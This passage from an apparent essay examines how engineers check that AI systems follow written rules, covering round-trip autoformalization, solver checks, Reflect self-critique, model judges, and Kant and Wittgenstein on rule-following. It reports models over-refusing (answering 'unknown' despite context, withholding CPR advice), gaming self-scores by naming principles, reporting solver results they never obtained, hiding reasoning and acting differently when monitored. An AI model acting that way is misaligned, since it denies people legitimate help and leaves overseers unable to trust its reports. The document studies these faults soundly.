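A formula compiles if it obeys the grammar of the formal language, which software can check, but it can compile and still mean the wrong thing. If the rule is that every patient must have a nurse on call, a formula that requires every nurse to have a patient on call compiles just as well. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) reports that language models also drop or reverse negations, leave out premises and add clauses that the source does not contain. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), a paper on mathematical statements,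 notes that a programmer can run her code to see whether it does what she wanted, but nobody can run an English sentence to see whether a formula matches it.

### A round trip through English

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, get around this by comparing one formula with another. Their method has four steps:

1. The model translates the rule into a formula.
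2. In a separate call, the model describes the formula in English without seeing the rule.
3. In a third call, the model translates the description into a second formula, without seeing the rule or the first formula.
4. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent.

The solver is a program that determines whether any situation would make a given formula true. Here it looks for a situation in which one of the two formulas is true and the other false. It returns SAT, short for "satisfiable", if there is such a situation, which means the formulas differ, and UNSAT if there is none, which means they are equivalent and the rule passes. If one formula requires a fishing licence from people aged 17 or over and the other from people over 17, the solver returns SAT and can give a 17-year-old as a counterexample.

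Running a real solver is important at this step. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models formulas about confidentiality agreements and asked what the solver would conclude. All five sometimes reported a definite result when the actual solver found that the formulas did not determine an answer. GPT did this in 15.3% of cases and Qwen in 52.5% (28.6% excluding invalid inputs).

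When the two formulas differ, a language model reads the rule, both formulas and the description. It checks the three translations in order, identifies the first one that changed the meaning, and explains the mismatch. The system then redoes that translation with the explanation as guidance, followed by any later translations. The process stops when the formulas agree or after three rounds.

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared targeted repair with redoing a random translation and with starting again from the rule. The table gives the percentage of rules that passed.

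| Rules and model | No repair | Random translation redone | Everything redone | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Targeted repair worked best with Claude, but with GPT, starting again worked better unless Claude did the diagnosis. GPT identified the first translation as the faulty one in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. This was partly because the instructions told it to examine the first translation first and stop at the first fault. When the researchers asked GPT to consider all three translations together, the share for traffic rules fell from 84% to 9%, so its diagnoses depended heavily on the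 instructions.

Some rules failed under every method. They were mostly of four kinds:

- rules that need a concept missing from the fixed vocabulary, so that the two formulas use different substitutes;
- rules with compound conditions, where the two formulas combine "and" and "or" differently;
- rules with exceptions, where the description restates the exception as a positive rule and the second formula then reverses its meaning;
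- rules with a numerical limit that depends on something else, where the translations often lose the dependence.

### Are formulas that pass more faithful?

Amrollahi and colleagues also measured drift in meaning. They used a smaller language model to estimate, in both directions, whether each rule and the English description of its formula implied or contradicted each other. They sorted the results into six categories (equivalent, strengthened, weakened, related, unrelated and contradictory) and counted only the last two as drift. Pooled over all the methods, the meaning drifted in 16.2% of the rules that passed and 28.7% of those that failed.

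Passing is therefore evidence of faithfulness, but the measure is noisy. The descriptions tend to repeat the formal vocabulary, which makes them wordier than the law, and the smaller model often classifies wordier text as strengthened even when the formula is right. It also tends to judge sentences by the words they share. A bad description can make a good formula count as drift. The pooled figures also include the same 227 rules up to seven times each, once for every combination of model and method, so they are weaker evidence than 1,585 independent results would be.

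One of the researchers also read 25 rules with Claude's formulas, without knowing which had passed, and judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The other four each had a detail wrong, but none badly distorted its rule. These results agree with the drift figures, but the sample is small. If passing had nothing to do with faithfulness, a split at least this favourable to the check would still occur about one time in five. The results also suggest that many failures are false alarms.

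Much of the improvement from repair may come from fixing false alarms. A machine would use only the first formula, since the description and the second formula exist just for the check. But on traffic rules, Claude named the first translation as the source of the error in only 25% of its diagnoses, so about three quarters of the repairs left the first formula unchanged. With Claude, the number of traffic rules that passed rose from 67 to 128, but the number with drift fell only from 18 to 15. Over both models and both legal codes, targeted repair raised the number of passes from 258 to 378 out of 453, and cases of drift fell from 86 to 80. The repairs made the formulas agree much more often, but there is little evidence that they made the first formula more faithful.

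### An exception that both formulas leave out

Suppose that the care centre has this rule: "The robot must tell a patient her test results when they arrive, unless she has asked not to know." A faithful formula would be

∀p (Arrived(p) ∧ ¬AskedNotToKnow(p) → MustTell(p)),

where ∀p means "for every patient p" and the arrow means "if ... then". The model overlooks the exception and writes

∀p (Arrived(p) → MustTell(p)).

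Asked to describe this formula, the model correctly writes, "The robot must tell every patient her test results when they arrive." From that sentence it produces a second formula:

∀p (¬MustTell(p) → ¬Arrived(p)).

In words, if the robot doesn't have to tell a patient her results, then the results haven't arrived. The two formulas look different, but no situation makes one true and the other false, so the solver returns UNSAT and the rule passes. The robot will then tell a patient her results even if she has asked not to know them.

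The check passed here because the second and third translations were both perfect. If the description matches the first formula and the second formula matches the description, the two formulas must be equivalent, whatever the original rule was. So a mistake in the first translation can't make the check fail unless something also goes wrong later. Comparing the formulas is then like Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of the morning newspaper to confirm the first. Passing is probably still a good sign, because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again, which makes later mistakes more likely too.

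The drift measure would probably miss this mistake too. A duty to tell every patient is stricter than a duty with an exception, so the description belongs in the "strengthened" category, which doesn't count as drift. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect an omission that appears in both formulas. They advise against using the formulas in safety-critical systems without expert review.

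Having several models translate the rule independently can miss such mistakes, because models often make the same ones. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more errors in common.

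A single model's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that its answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each difficult science question 50 times. For GPT-4.1, an older model, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed. Two models are less likely to write the same wrong formula by chance than to pick the same wrong option out of four, but both could easily leave out the same clause.

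Clark and Katz therefore check formulas with a program that uses, instead of a language model, a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The program derives the possible meanings of the original sentence, and a solver compares each one with the model's formula. The program accepts the formula if it is equivalent to any of these meanings, rejects it only after ruling out all of them, and otherwise gives no verdict. For the rule about test results, it would derive a formula that includes the exception, or give no verdict if it could not handle the word "unless".

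When Clark and Katz used this check to filter formulas for reasoning problems, every answer the system gave was correct. The check also helped language models repair faulty formulas. They repaired 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with it, and 62.6% when they could see the closest meaning that the grammar allowed. But one of the test sets, ProofWriter, uses synthetic or simplified English, as Wang and colleagues point out, and legal sentences are much harder.

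### Matching the rule phrase by phrase

Another way to find a missing exception is to look for the part of the formula that corresponds to each phrase of the rule. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called FaithAlign. It contains 460 mathematical statements with formulas in Lean, and 4,982 expert-marked links between the two, each either faithful or unfaithful. A phrase counts as a defect if it should have a counterpart in the formula but has none, as the words "unless she has asked not to know" would in the example.

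The links can also connect a formula to definitions elsewhere in the source. For example, a linear algebra textbook uses the letter F for either the real or the complex numbers. A formula in an earlier test set covered only the complex numbers, and it was treated as the correct answer until other experts noticed the error.

GPT-6 Astra was the best of the eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8%. This score combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and gives partial credit for marking roughly the right phrase. Astra was far better at judging whether a formula had any defect, with an average accuracy of 93.1% over faithful and unfaithful formulas. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective formulas, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When it missed a defect, this was usually because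 it had not linked the relevant phrases rather than because it had misjudged a link.

An engineer could therefore use a model like this to learn that a formula is wrong, but fixing the reported defects may not make it right. Asking the model again about the same formula may not help much, because on average nearly two thirds of the defects went unnoticed in all three attempts.

In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) match clauses for a more practical purpose in Monty, a tool that formalises statements about what a piece of Java code should do. A language model writes several candidate formulas and describes each in English. The model then checks whether every clause of the original has a match in the description and whether the description adds anything. It scores each candidate from −1 to 1, and Monty discards those that average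 below 0.6 over eight attempts.

On the main test set of 416 statements, GPT-oss's first formula was correct 85.3% of the time, while 92.8% of the formulas that Monty returned were correct. The share of correct formulas rose more with Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller model, from 75.0% to 91.6%. With Claude Opus 4.8, tested on a smaller sample, it rose only from 90.6% to 92.6%.

The clause score alone is a weak guide. Given one correct and one incorrect formula, it would rank the correct one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking a model whether the formula matches the statement has a success rate of about 62%. Monty also runs the code to see whether each candidate formula holds, which is useful when people disagree about what a statement means.

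### When a sentence has more than one meaning

"Every patient must have a nurse on call" could mean that each patient needs some nurse, or that one nurse must be on call for all of them. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of the sentences had more than one legitimate translation. The round trip can hide this ambiguity because, if the first formula expresses one meaning and is described carefully, the second formula repeats that meaning. The rule then passes without anyone learning that it could be read another way.

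Feng and colleagues use a third label, "undecidable", when the available text supports both a faithful and an unfaithful reading. To test whether models can identify such cases, they removed the surrounding context from 146 items, which made 85 of them undecidable. Astra, the best model, correctly identified only 28.2% of the 85. Given context that settled the meaning, it classified 96.9% of the faithful versions and all of the unfaithful ones correctly. Astra could therefore interpret the text either way when given context, but without it usually chose one reading and failed to detect the ambiguity.

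Clark and Katz's program accepts a formula if it matches any meaning that the grammar allows. This is a reasonable way to catch mistranslations, but the centre may have intended only one of those meanings. Grammar also can't determine whether a misleading but true remark counts as deceiving a patient, because that depends on the meaning of "deceive".

Monty keeps the best candidate that holds for the code and the best one that doesn't, finds a case on which they differ, and prompts the user to say whether the intended statement would be true in that case. For a statement about adding an item to a list, the deciding case was an empty value. Liu and colleagues simulated the user with a program that had the right answer. With each model, the question came up for only 9 of the 416 statements. The choice was correct in all nine cases with GPT-oss and in seven with Qwen.

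A moral rule has no code to test an encoding against, but engineers could ask the managers about a case on which two encodings differ. The remark about the doctor in surgery would be such a case for the rule against deceiving patients. The managers can say whether the remark breaks the rule without reading any logic, though they may first have to decide what they want the rule to mean.

Asking about single cases could take a long time. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, arrange the candidate formulas by strength, so that the solver and a language model can narrow down what remains unclear. Take three encodings of "do not deceive patients":

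- **A:** the robot never lies, never misleads with true statements and never lets a patient keep a false belief by staying silent;
- **B:** the robot never lies and never misleads with true statements;
- **C:** the robot never lies.

A implies B, and B implies C, so the language model needs to judge only the differences between neighbouring formulas, not each formula as a whole. For example, it considers whether a robot that never lies but sometimes misleads with true statements would satisfy the rule. Suppose the context makes clear that the rule forbids lying and allows silence, but not whether it allows misleading true statements. B is then safe to enforce, because the rule permits everything B permits. Patients can safely rely on C, because the rule guarantees at least that much. The case where C is true and B is false remains unclear, so the engineers can ask the managers a precise question: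 may the robot mislead patients with true statements?

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on security rules for Amazon's cloud services. They call a formula unsafe if it permits something the rule forbids. In 20 cases that experts judged, the method never selected an unsafe formula, whereas choosing the most common formula gave an unsafe one in 25% of cases. Asking the same model about each formula as a whole also led to an unsafe selection in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. In a larger set of 152 rules, people inspected only the suspicious selections and found three unsafe ones, so there may be more among the rest.

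The same model wrote the candidates and judged the differences between them, so one misreading could affect both steps. Acar and Goldweber proved that the selection is safe if the model never wrongly accepts a weaker formula, but they acknowledge that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence".

Choosing the stricter encoding of a moral principle is safe only with respect to that principle, because it may violate another. Under encoding A, the robot would have to correct a patient with dementia who thinks that her late husband is still alive. This would prevent deception, but it could violate a duty not to cause needless distress.

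### From traffic law to moral principles

Some rules for care robots are structured much like statutes. The exercise rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote has a default and three exceptions in a fixed order, so language models would probably have the same trouble with it as with the Texas rules that have exceptions and compound conditions. Tests on legal rules are a good guide to whether a model can preserve this kind of structure.

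A text can leave out assumptions that a strict proof requires. Wang and colleagues reviewed 400 pairs, each made up of a passage from a confidentiality agreement and a statement that might follow from it. In 71 pairs, the statement was originally labelled as following from the passage, but strict logic neither proved nor refuted it, often because an assumption was missing. For example, one agreement covered information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would assume that this includes speech, but a proof requires the extra premise that speech is a form of disclosure. Even trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. Language models tended to fill such gaps with their own assumptions, including obligations that the contract didn't mention.

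Moral principles leave even more unstated. The managers who wrote "do not deceive patients" presumably didn't mean to ban surprise birthday parties, but no definition or neighbouring clause makes this clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the smallest sets of extra assumptions that would change its verdict and show them to a lawyer, who would decide which to accept. For a moral rule, the managers could make that decision. A court can settle what an unclear statute requires, and the managers have similar authority over what their instruction means, but not over whether deceiving a patient is wrong.

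Another difference is that speed limits apply to drivers whatever their reasons for speeding, while a moral verdict in Olson's logic concerns an act done for a particular purpose. A model could therefore translate every traffic rule correctly and still leave the purpose out of a Kantian maxim.

The round trip may also be least informative for the broadest principles. The Texas formulas used a vocabulary of close to 200 terms for driving, which the researchers drafted and revised with a model's help. Suppose that the care centre's vocabulary includes the single term "deceives". The model can then translate "do not deceive patients" as

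∀p ¬Deceives(robot, p),

which is easy to describe in English and translate back. The rule would pass almost every time, and the result would be the same whether the definition of "deceives" covered misleading but true statements or only lies, because both formulas use the same term.

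## Can a model judge its own answers against written principles?

The care centre could leave "do not deceive patients" in English instead of translating it into logic. A language model would then answer patients and check its own answers against that sentence. This would avoid errors in the formula, but the model could still misread the sentence or fail to apply it to a particular case.

### From constitutional AI to Reflect

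Researchers at the AI company Anthropic popularised this approach in 2022 with constitutional AI, which uses a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. During training, the model criticised and revised its own answers using one randomly chosen principle at a time, and the results became training data. The finished model didn't repeat the check when it answered users.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, moved the check to the moment of use. Their method needs no training and has four steps:

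1. The model receives the whole constitution along with the user's question, and writes an answer.
2. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 on how well it conforms to each principle.
3. If every score is at least 3, the user gets the answer unchanged.
4. If any score is lower, the model writes a critique of the answer and then a revised version, which goes to the user.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The model describes licensed dealers and American law. It scores its answer 4 for being concise but 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, so it adds a passage on how communities disagree about guns.

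Bell and colleagues tested Reflect on GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral-7B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They wrote two unusual constitutions, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had already learned. One has twelve principles, including calls for gentle humour, postcolonial critiques and attention to the next seven generations. The other has ten, including one about mentioning major events in US history. For each constitution, the models answered 500 prompts from a collection designed to provoke bad answers. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every answer on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The table gives the percentage of scores that were violations.

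| Constitution and model | Principles in the prompt only | With Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles, GPT | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Twelve principles, Claude | 47.3 | 13.3 |
| Twelve principles, Mistral | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Ten principles, GPT | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Ten principles, Claude | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Ten principles, Mistral | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Each of the 500 answers received 12 scores, for a total of 6,000. GPT's violations fell from 463 to 207, which is still about two for every five answers.

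The improvement suggests that models often break a principle and can detect the violation when they review the answer. A self-check is good at catching these slips but much less likely to catch a misreading of the principle, because the same model writes and scores the answer. If the care robot's model takes "deceive" to mean "lie", it may tell the patient that the doctor has been in surgery all morning, give the remark 5 out of 5 for honesty and never revise it.

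### When a revision makes things worse

Reflect also raises false alarms. Bell and colleagues report that models tend to find violations in their own answers where GPT-4.1 finds none, though they don't give a rate. One low score triggers a revision, so a longer constitution makes unnecessary revisions more likely. Suppose a model wrongly gives a low score 5% of the time when an answer satisfies a principle, and these errors are independent. With twelve principles, it would revise 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, of the answers that satisfy all of them.

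Revising a good answer can spoil it, and even a justified revision can break a principle the first answer respected. In another of the printed examples, a user asks Claude how to take notes in lectures. The first answer ends with a remark about note-taking during the Industrial Revolution. Claude generously scores this answer 3 on the principle about US history but only 2 on local resources, so it rewrites the answer around campus libraries and learning centres. The new answer contains no history. Reflect ran for only one round in these experiments, so Claude sent the revised answer without scoring it and didn't notice the omission.

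More rounds of revision can reduce violations, but they require processing more text. Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine, an older method that repeatedly criticises and revises an answer. Under the twelve principles, it cut GPT's violation rate to 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for Reflect. But it processed 28 times as much text as a single answer required, while Reflect processed only five times as much. The researchers also tried a constitution of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which GPT already followed almost perfectly. Violations there rose from 0.27% to 0.53% with Self-Refine and fell to 0.20% with Reflect. Those percentages represent only a handful of violations, so the differences could be due to chance, but repeated revision clearly can't improve much on first answers that are already good.

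### Training a model to check itself

Later in the year, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to answer, evaluate, criticise and revise in one go. The trained model gives a brief assessment instead of scoring its answer on each principle, and decides whether to keep or revise the answer.

The models first trained on examples in which GPT-4.1 evaluated and revised answers, learning to imitate them. They then went through reinforcement learning, with another model as judge. A model earned rewards if its first answer beat the untrained model's answer and if its revision beat its own first answer. Each prompt used principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so that the models would learn to apply principles in general rather than memorise a fixed list.

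Claude Opus 4.8 then compared pairs of answers under principles that the models had not seen in training. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with untrained models that had the principles in their prompts. Against untrained models using a version of Reflect, they won 66.8% to 86.9%. Their rate of serious violations was also 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points lower than that of the models with prompts alone. But under medical and financial principles, most of the differences in violations were too small to distinguish from chance.

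One of the five models improved almost as much when its own untrained version replaced the stronger judge in the second phase. It won 89.2% of comparisons with the prompt-only version, compared with 94.7% when the stronger judge was used. So a model's verdicts on its own answers can be good enough to improve them, although this model had also learned from GPT-4.1's examples in the first phase.

Training also made the models revise more often. Across the four models with published figures, the trained versions revised an average of 96.7% of their answers, compared with 57.2% for Reflect. Qwen changed the most, from 21% to 100%. The rewards probably encouraged this, since a model that kept its first answer could never earn the reward for a successful revision. When both methods revised, the two Olmo models' advantage over Reflect shrank to a difference that could be due to chance, so part of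 their gain came from revising more often.

If the care centre's robot revises every answer, the staff can't tell from its decision to revise which answers it found faulty. If it revised only those answers, they could read them and learn which principles it has trouble with.

The trained models can also overdo a principle. Bell and colleagues tested one of them on BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of its questions don't give enough information to choose between several people, so the right answer is "unknown". The other half include that information. The model's principles were to answer "unknown" when the context didn't settle the question and to rely on the context otherwise.

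| Model and principles | Correct when information is missing | Correct when information is given |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no principles | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| Untrained, with principles | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Trained, with principles | 97.0% | 5.4% |

On the first kind of question, the trained model seemed to follow the principle almost perfectly, but on the second kind it answered "unknown" almost regardless of the context. It did much the same when the researchers reversed the principles and told it to choose people by stereotype. This suggests that the written principles had little to do with its answers, even though few people would want it to obey the reversed ones. A care robot with this fault would avoid misleading a patient about her daughter's visit only by claiming not to know about it, even with the calendar in front of it.

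### Scores that reward naming a principle

Principles like these have no answer key, so researchers usually have another model score the answers. Bell and colleagues think GPT-4.1 probably gives higher scores to answers that explicitly list the principles, even though an answer can follow them without listing them.

In an example of this problem from the paper itself, a user asks for ways to hurt people through online trolling. Under one of the twelve principles, based on the Japanese idea of *ma*, the model should leave space for silence and for what is unsaid. GPT-4.1-Mini declines to help in a long list of remarks, one of which mentions that *ma* can calm a conflict. It gives itself 5 out of 5 for *ma*, even though the answer only mentions silence and doesn't leave space for it. A care robot could similarly score well on honesty by beginning every remark with "to be completely honest",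 whether or not the remarks were honest.

Bell and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-Mini on answers that Reflect had revised. Its average score without the constitution rose from 1.68 to 4.60. But they note that running Reflect on models trained this way can make the final answers worse. One explanation they consider is that the models learned to name the principles, which helped bad answers pass the self-evaluation. If so, the 4.60 is also too high, because GPT-4.1 has the same weakness. This may also help explain why Mistral, the smallest of the three models, had the fewest violations under the twelve principles.

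Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to rate answers under the two constitutions, and the ratings offer some reassurance. On whether an answer violated a principle, GPT-4.1 agreed with these people 89% of the time under one constitution and 81% under the other, and they agreed with each other 85% and 80% of the time. But when violations are rare, raters often agree by chance. Two raters who each reported a violation at random in 10% of cases would agree 82% of the time. The people also saw the names of the principles, so they too may have rated answers higher for repeating them.

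The judge in the later study, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with human raters much less often on close comparisons than on easy ones. On new, medical and financial principles, it agreed with the majority of raters in 62 of 65 comparisons between a trained model and one with only a prompt. When the rival answer came from Reflect, it agreed with them in 34 of 61, where the possible verdicts were a win for either side or a tie. People still preferred the trained model's answers about 74% of the time in those 61 comparisons, so the overall result stands. A centre should not rely on this judge alone to decide which of two fairly good answers better respects a principle.

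Bell and colleagues left a test on legal principles out of their main results because they couldn't validate the judge. Trained Qwen won only 15.8% of comparisons with its prompt-only version with 12 legal principles, but 48.7% with the full list of 53. People who compared answers from another trained model under the 12 principles preferred that model's answers by a wide margin.

### Unclear principles and poor application

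*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each developer's model follows that developer's published rules, with the same model as judge. Anthropic's model passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%, although Google's rules came from Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. *SpecEval* used questions chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

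A low score is informative because it means the model judged that its own answers violate the principles. A high score would show only that the model's answers match its verdicts, which could happen because it misread a rule the same way twice, a weakness this test shares with round-trip translation.

Sometimes the written rule is at fault. One of OpenAI's rules tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid advice that could injure someone if it is wrong and to offer only generic safety tips. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations. A model that applied the rule this strictly would withhold instructions that could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues think that the judges followed the letter of the rule but not its spirit, and that the wording needs to be more precise. On this reading, the English sentence didn't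 accurately express what OpenAI wanted, so formal uncertainty remains even when a principle is left in ordinary language.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often model judges disagree. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two values, collected answers from five OpenAI models, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each answer complied with OpenAI's specification. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42.

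The researchers examined disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wants a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplies one. o3 found the answer compliant because it contains no falsehoods, while Claude found a violation because leaving out well-established theories makes the answer less accurate. Both judges knew what the answer contained, but the specification doesn't settle whether an omission can be inaccurate. The care centre's managers have left the same question open if they haven't decided whether saying nothing about something can deceive a patient.

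Unclear wording probably doesn't explain all the disagreement. Some of it may come from a difference in how strict the models are overall. Claude found fault with 48.1% of the answers and o3 with 35.5%, so they had to disagree on at least 12.6%, and they disagreed on about 32%. The scenarios also deliberately set values against each other, so they contain more unclear cases than ordinary conversations would.

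Disagreement can still help the people who write the principles. In scenarios where the five OpenAI models' answers differed most, all five broke the specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions that self-critique can't fix. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving out risky information. A researcher with a legitimate but risky question may therefore get an answer that breaks one rule or the other. The 9.7% comes from a majority vote of the judges, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough, so compliance rates should be reported with the method used to count the judges' votes.

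An engineer could separate the two causes by asking each judge the same question several times. If each judge gives the same verdict each time but the judges disagree with one another, the principle is probably unclear and the managers should clarify it. If a judge contradicts itself, it is applying the principle poorly, and new wording may not help.

### Defining a concept and using it

A robot that can explain what "deceive" means may still fail to recognise deception. People who can explain a concept well can usually recognise examples of it, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this often isn't true of language models. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word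 that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that it doesn't rhyme.

In a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it was asked to classify examples of the concept, produce new ones and edit others. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed about 40% of the producing tasks and about 40% of the editing tasks. A correct definition plus a few correct classifications was not a much better predictor than a correct definition alone of whether a model would get the next ten classifications right.

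Two further tests come closer to self-checking. In the first, a model produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later classified it in a separate conversation. The classification contradicted the original intention about 11% of the time on average, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In the second, a model wrote new questions about a concept it had handled correctly, answered them and graded the answers. It also graded slightly wrong answers that it had written on purpose. About 31% of the time, the grade did not match whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong. For o3-mini the figure was 33%, far higher than in the first test, so consistency on one kind of question is weak evidence of consistency on another.

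All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the BBQ results from late 2026 show the same pattern. A principle about missing information is easy to state, yet the trained model applied it to questions where nothing was missing. The centre would learn more by giving the robot cases than by asking it for a definition. The cases should include a lie, a misleading but true remark, a convenient silence and a novel read aloud. The novel is needed because a model that calls everything deception would get the other three right.

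### Do a model's stated reasons reveal how it applied a principle?

A written critique seems to offer more than a score, because people can read the reasons the model gives for changing its answer. In Reflect, the critique comes before the revision so that it can influence the new answer instead of justifying it afterwards. Bell and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the written reasoning may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

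Across all five models and three sets of principles, the untrained models refused 3,224 requests and the trained ones 3,179. But the share of refusals that came with an explanation based on the principles rose from 81% to 91% with training. The training may have taught the models to cite principles for decisions they would have made anyway, though the totals don't show whether they refused the same requests.

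The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

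One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether a remark would mislead a patient is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model like this might decide without writing anything down. Its critique could then be a true record of the decision or an explanation made up afterwards, and the two might read alike.

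Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests don't show how often models do this without being told to. Models sometimes perform differently when someone is monitoring them, so a robot that criticises itself carefully in a test may be less careful on the ward.

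Engineers can test whether a critique affects the revision by changing the critique, much as they can delete an assumption from a proof to see whether the proof needs it. Suppose the robot writes in its critique that the remark about surgery would mislead the patient, since the doctor read her scan last night. The engineers could replace this warning with "the remark is accurate" and have the robot write the revision again. If the robot still removes the remark, it didn't need the written warning. If it keeps the remark, the critique does influence what the robot tells patients, although the robot may also have reasons that it never writes down.

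## Can any rule-follower confirm that it is following the rule?

When the care robot reviews its own remark, it uses the same understanding of "deceive" that produced the remark. People have the same problem when they check themselves, and philosophers described it long before anyone tried to build a moral machine.

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), separates the understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, which decides whether a case falls under a rule. Suppose the managers fear that the robot will misapply "do not deceive patients", so they add a second rule: a remark deceives if it would give a reasonable patient a false belief. The robot must then judge what a reasonable patient would believe. A third rule could define that, but the robot would have to apply that rule too. Sooner or later it must apply a rule without another rule to guide it.

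Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can use but can't learn from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules, and even teach them well, but still misjudge a case. Some of the language models in the last section similarly defined a concept correctly but misclassified examples of it. Kant thinks examples sharpen judgement, but he adds that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them can end up with rules of thumb instead of principles.

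The regress is compatible with everyone applying rules correctly. A doctor with good judgement gets the case right, but whether she can confirm that she did is a separate question, which Ludwig Wittgenstein made famous.

### A second copy of the newspaper

Wittgenstein writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule". If the two were the same, nobody could break a rule by mistake. He imagines someone who writes a sign in a diary whenever a particular private sensation occurs. The diarist's only test of whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's is whether it seems the same. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's comment that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which Wittgenstein takes to mean that we can't talk about "right" here.

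Wittgenstein also considers a traveller who tries to check the time of a train by picturing the timetable page. The picture helps only if the traveller can test whether it is accurate. Otherwise, Wittgenstein thinks, picturing the page is like buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true. Every copy would carry the report whether it was true or false.

Comparing two copies of the same text can reveal a smudge or a missing page in one of them, but not an error printed in both. Similarly, self-critique catches a model's slips in applying a principle more reliably than its misreadings of that principle.

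### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, developed these remarks into a much more radical doubt. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus" or quaddition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* writes as

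x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57,
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Quaddition gives 4 for 2 and 2, 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56, just as addition does. Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she meant quus all along, the answer that accords with her past use of "plus" is 5.

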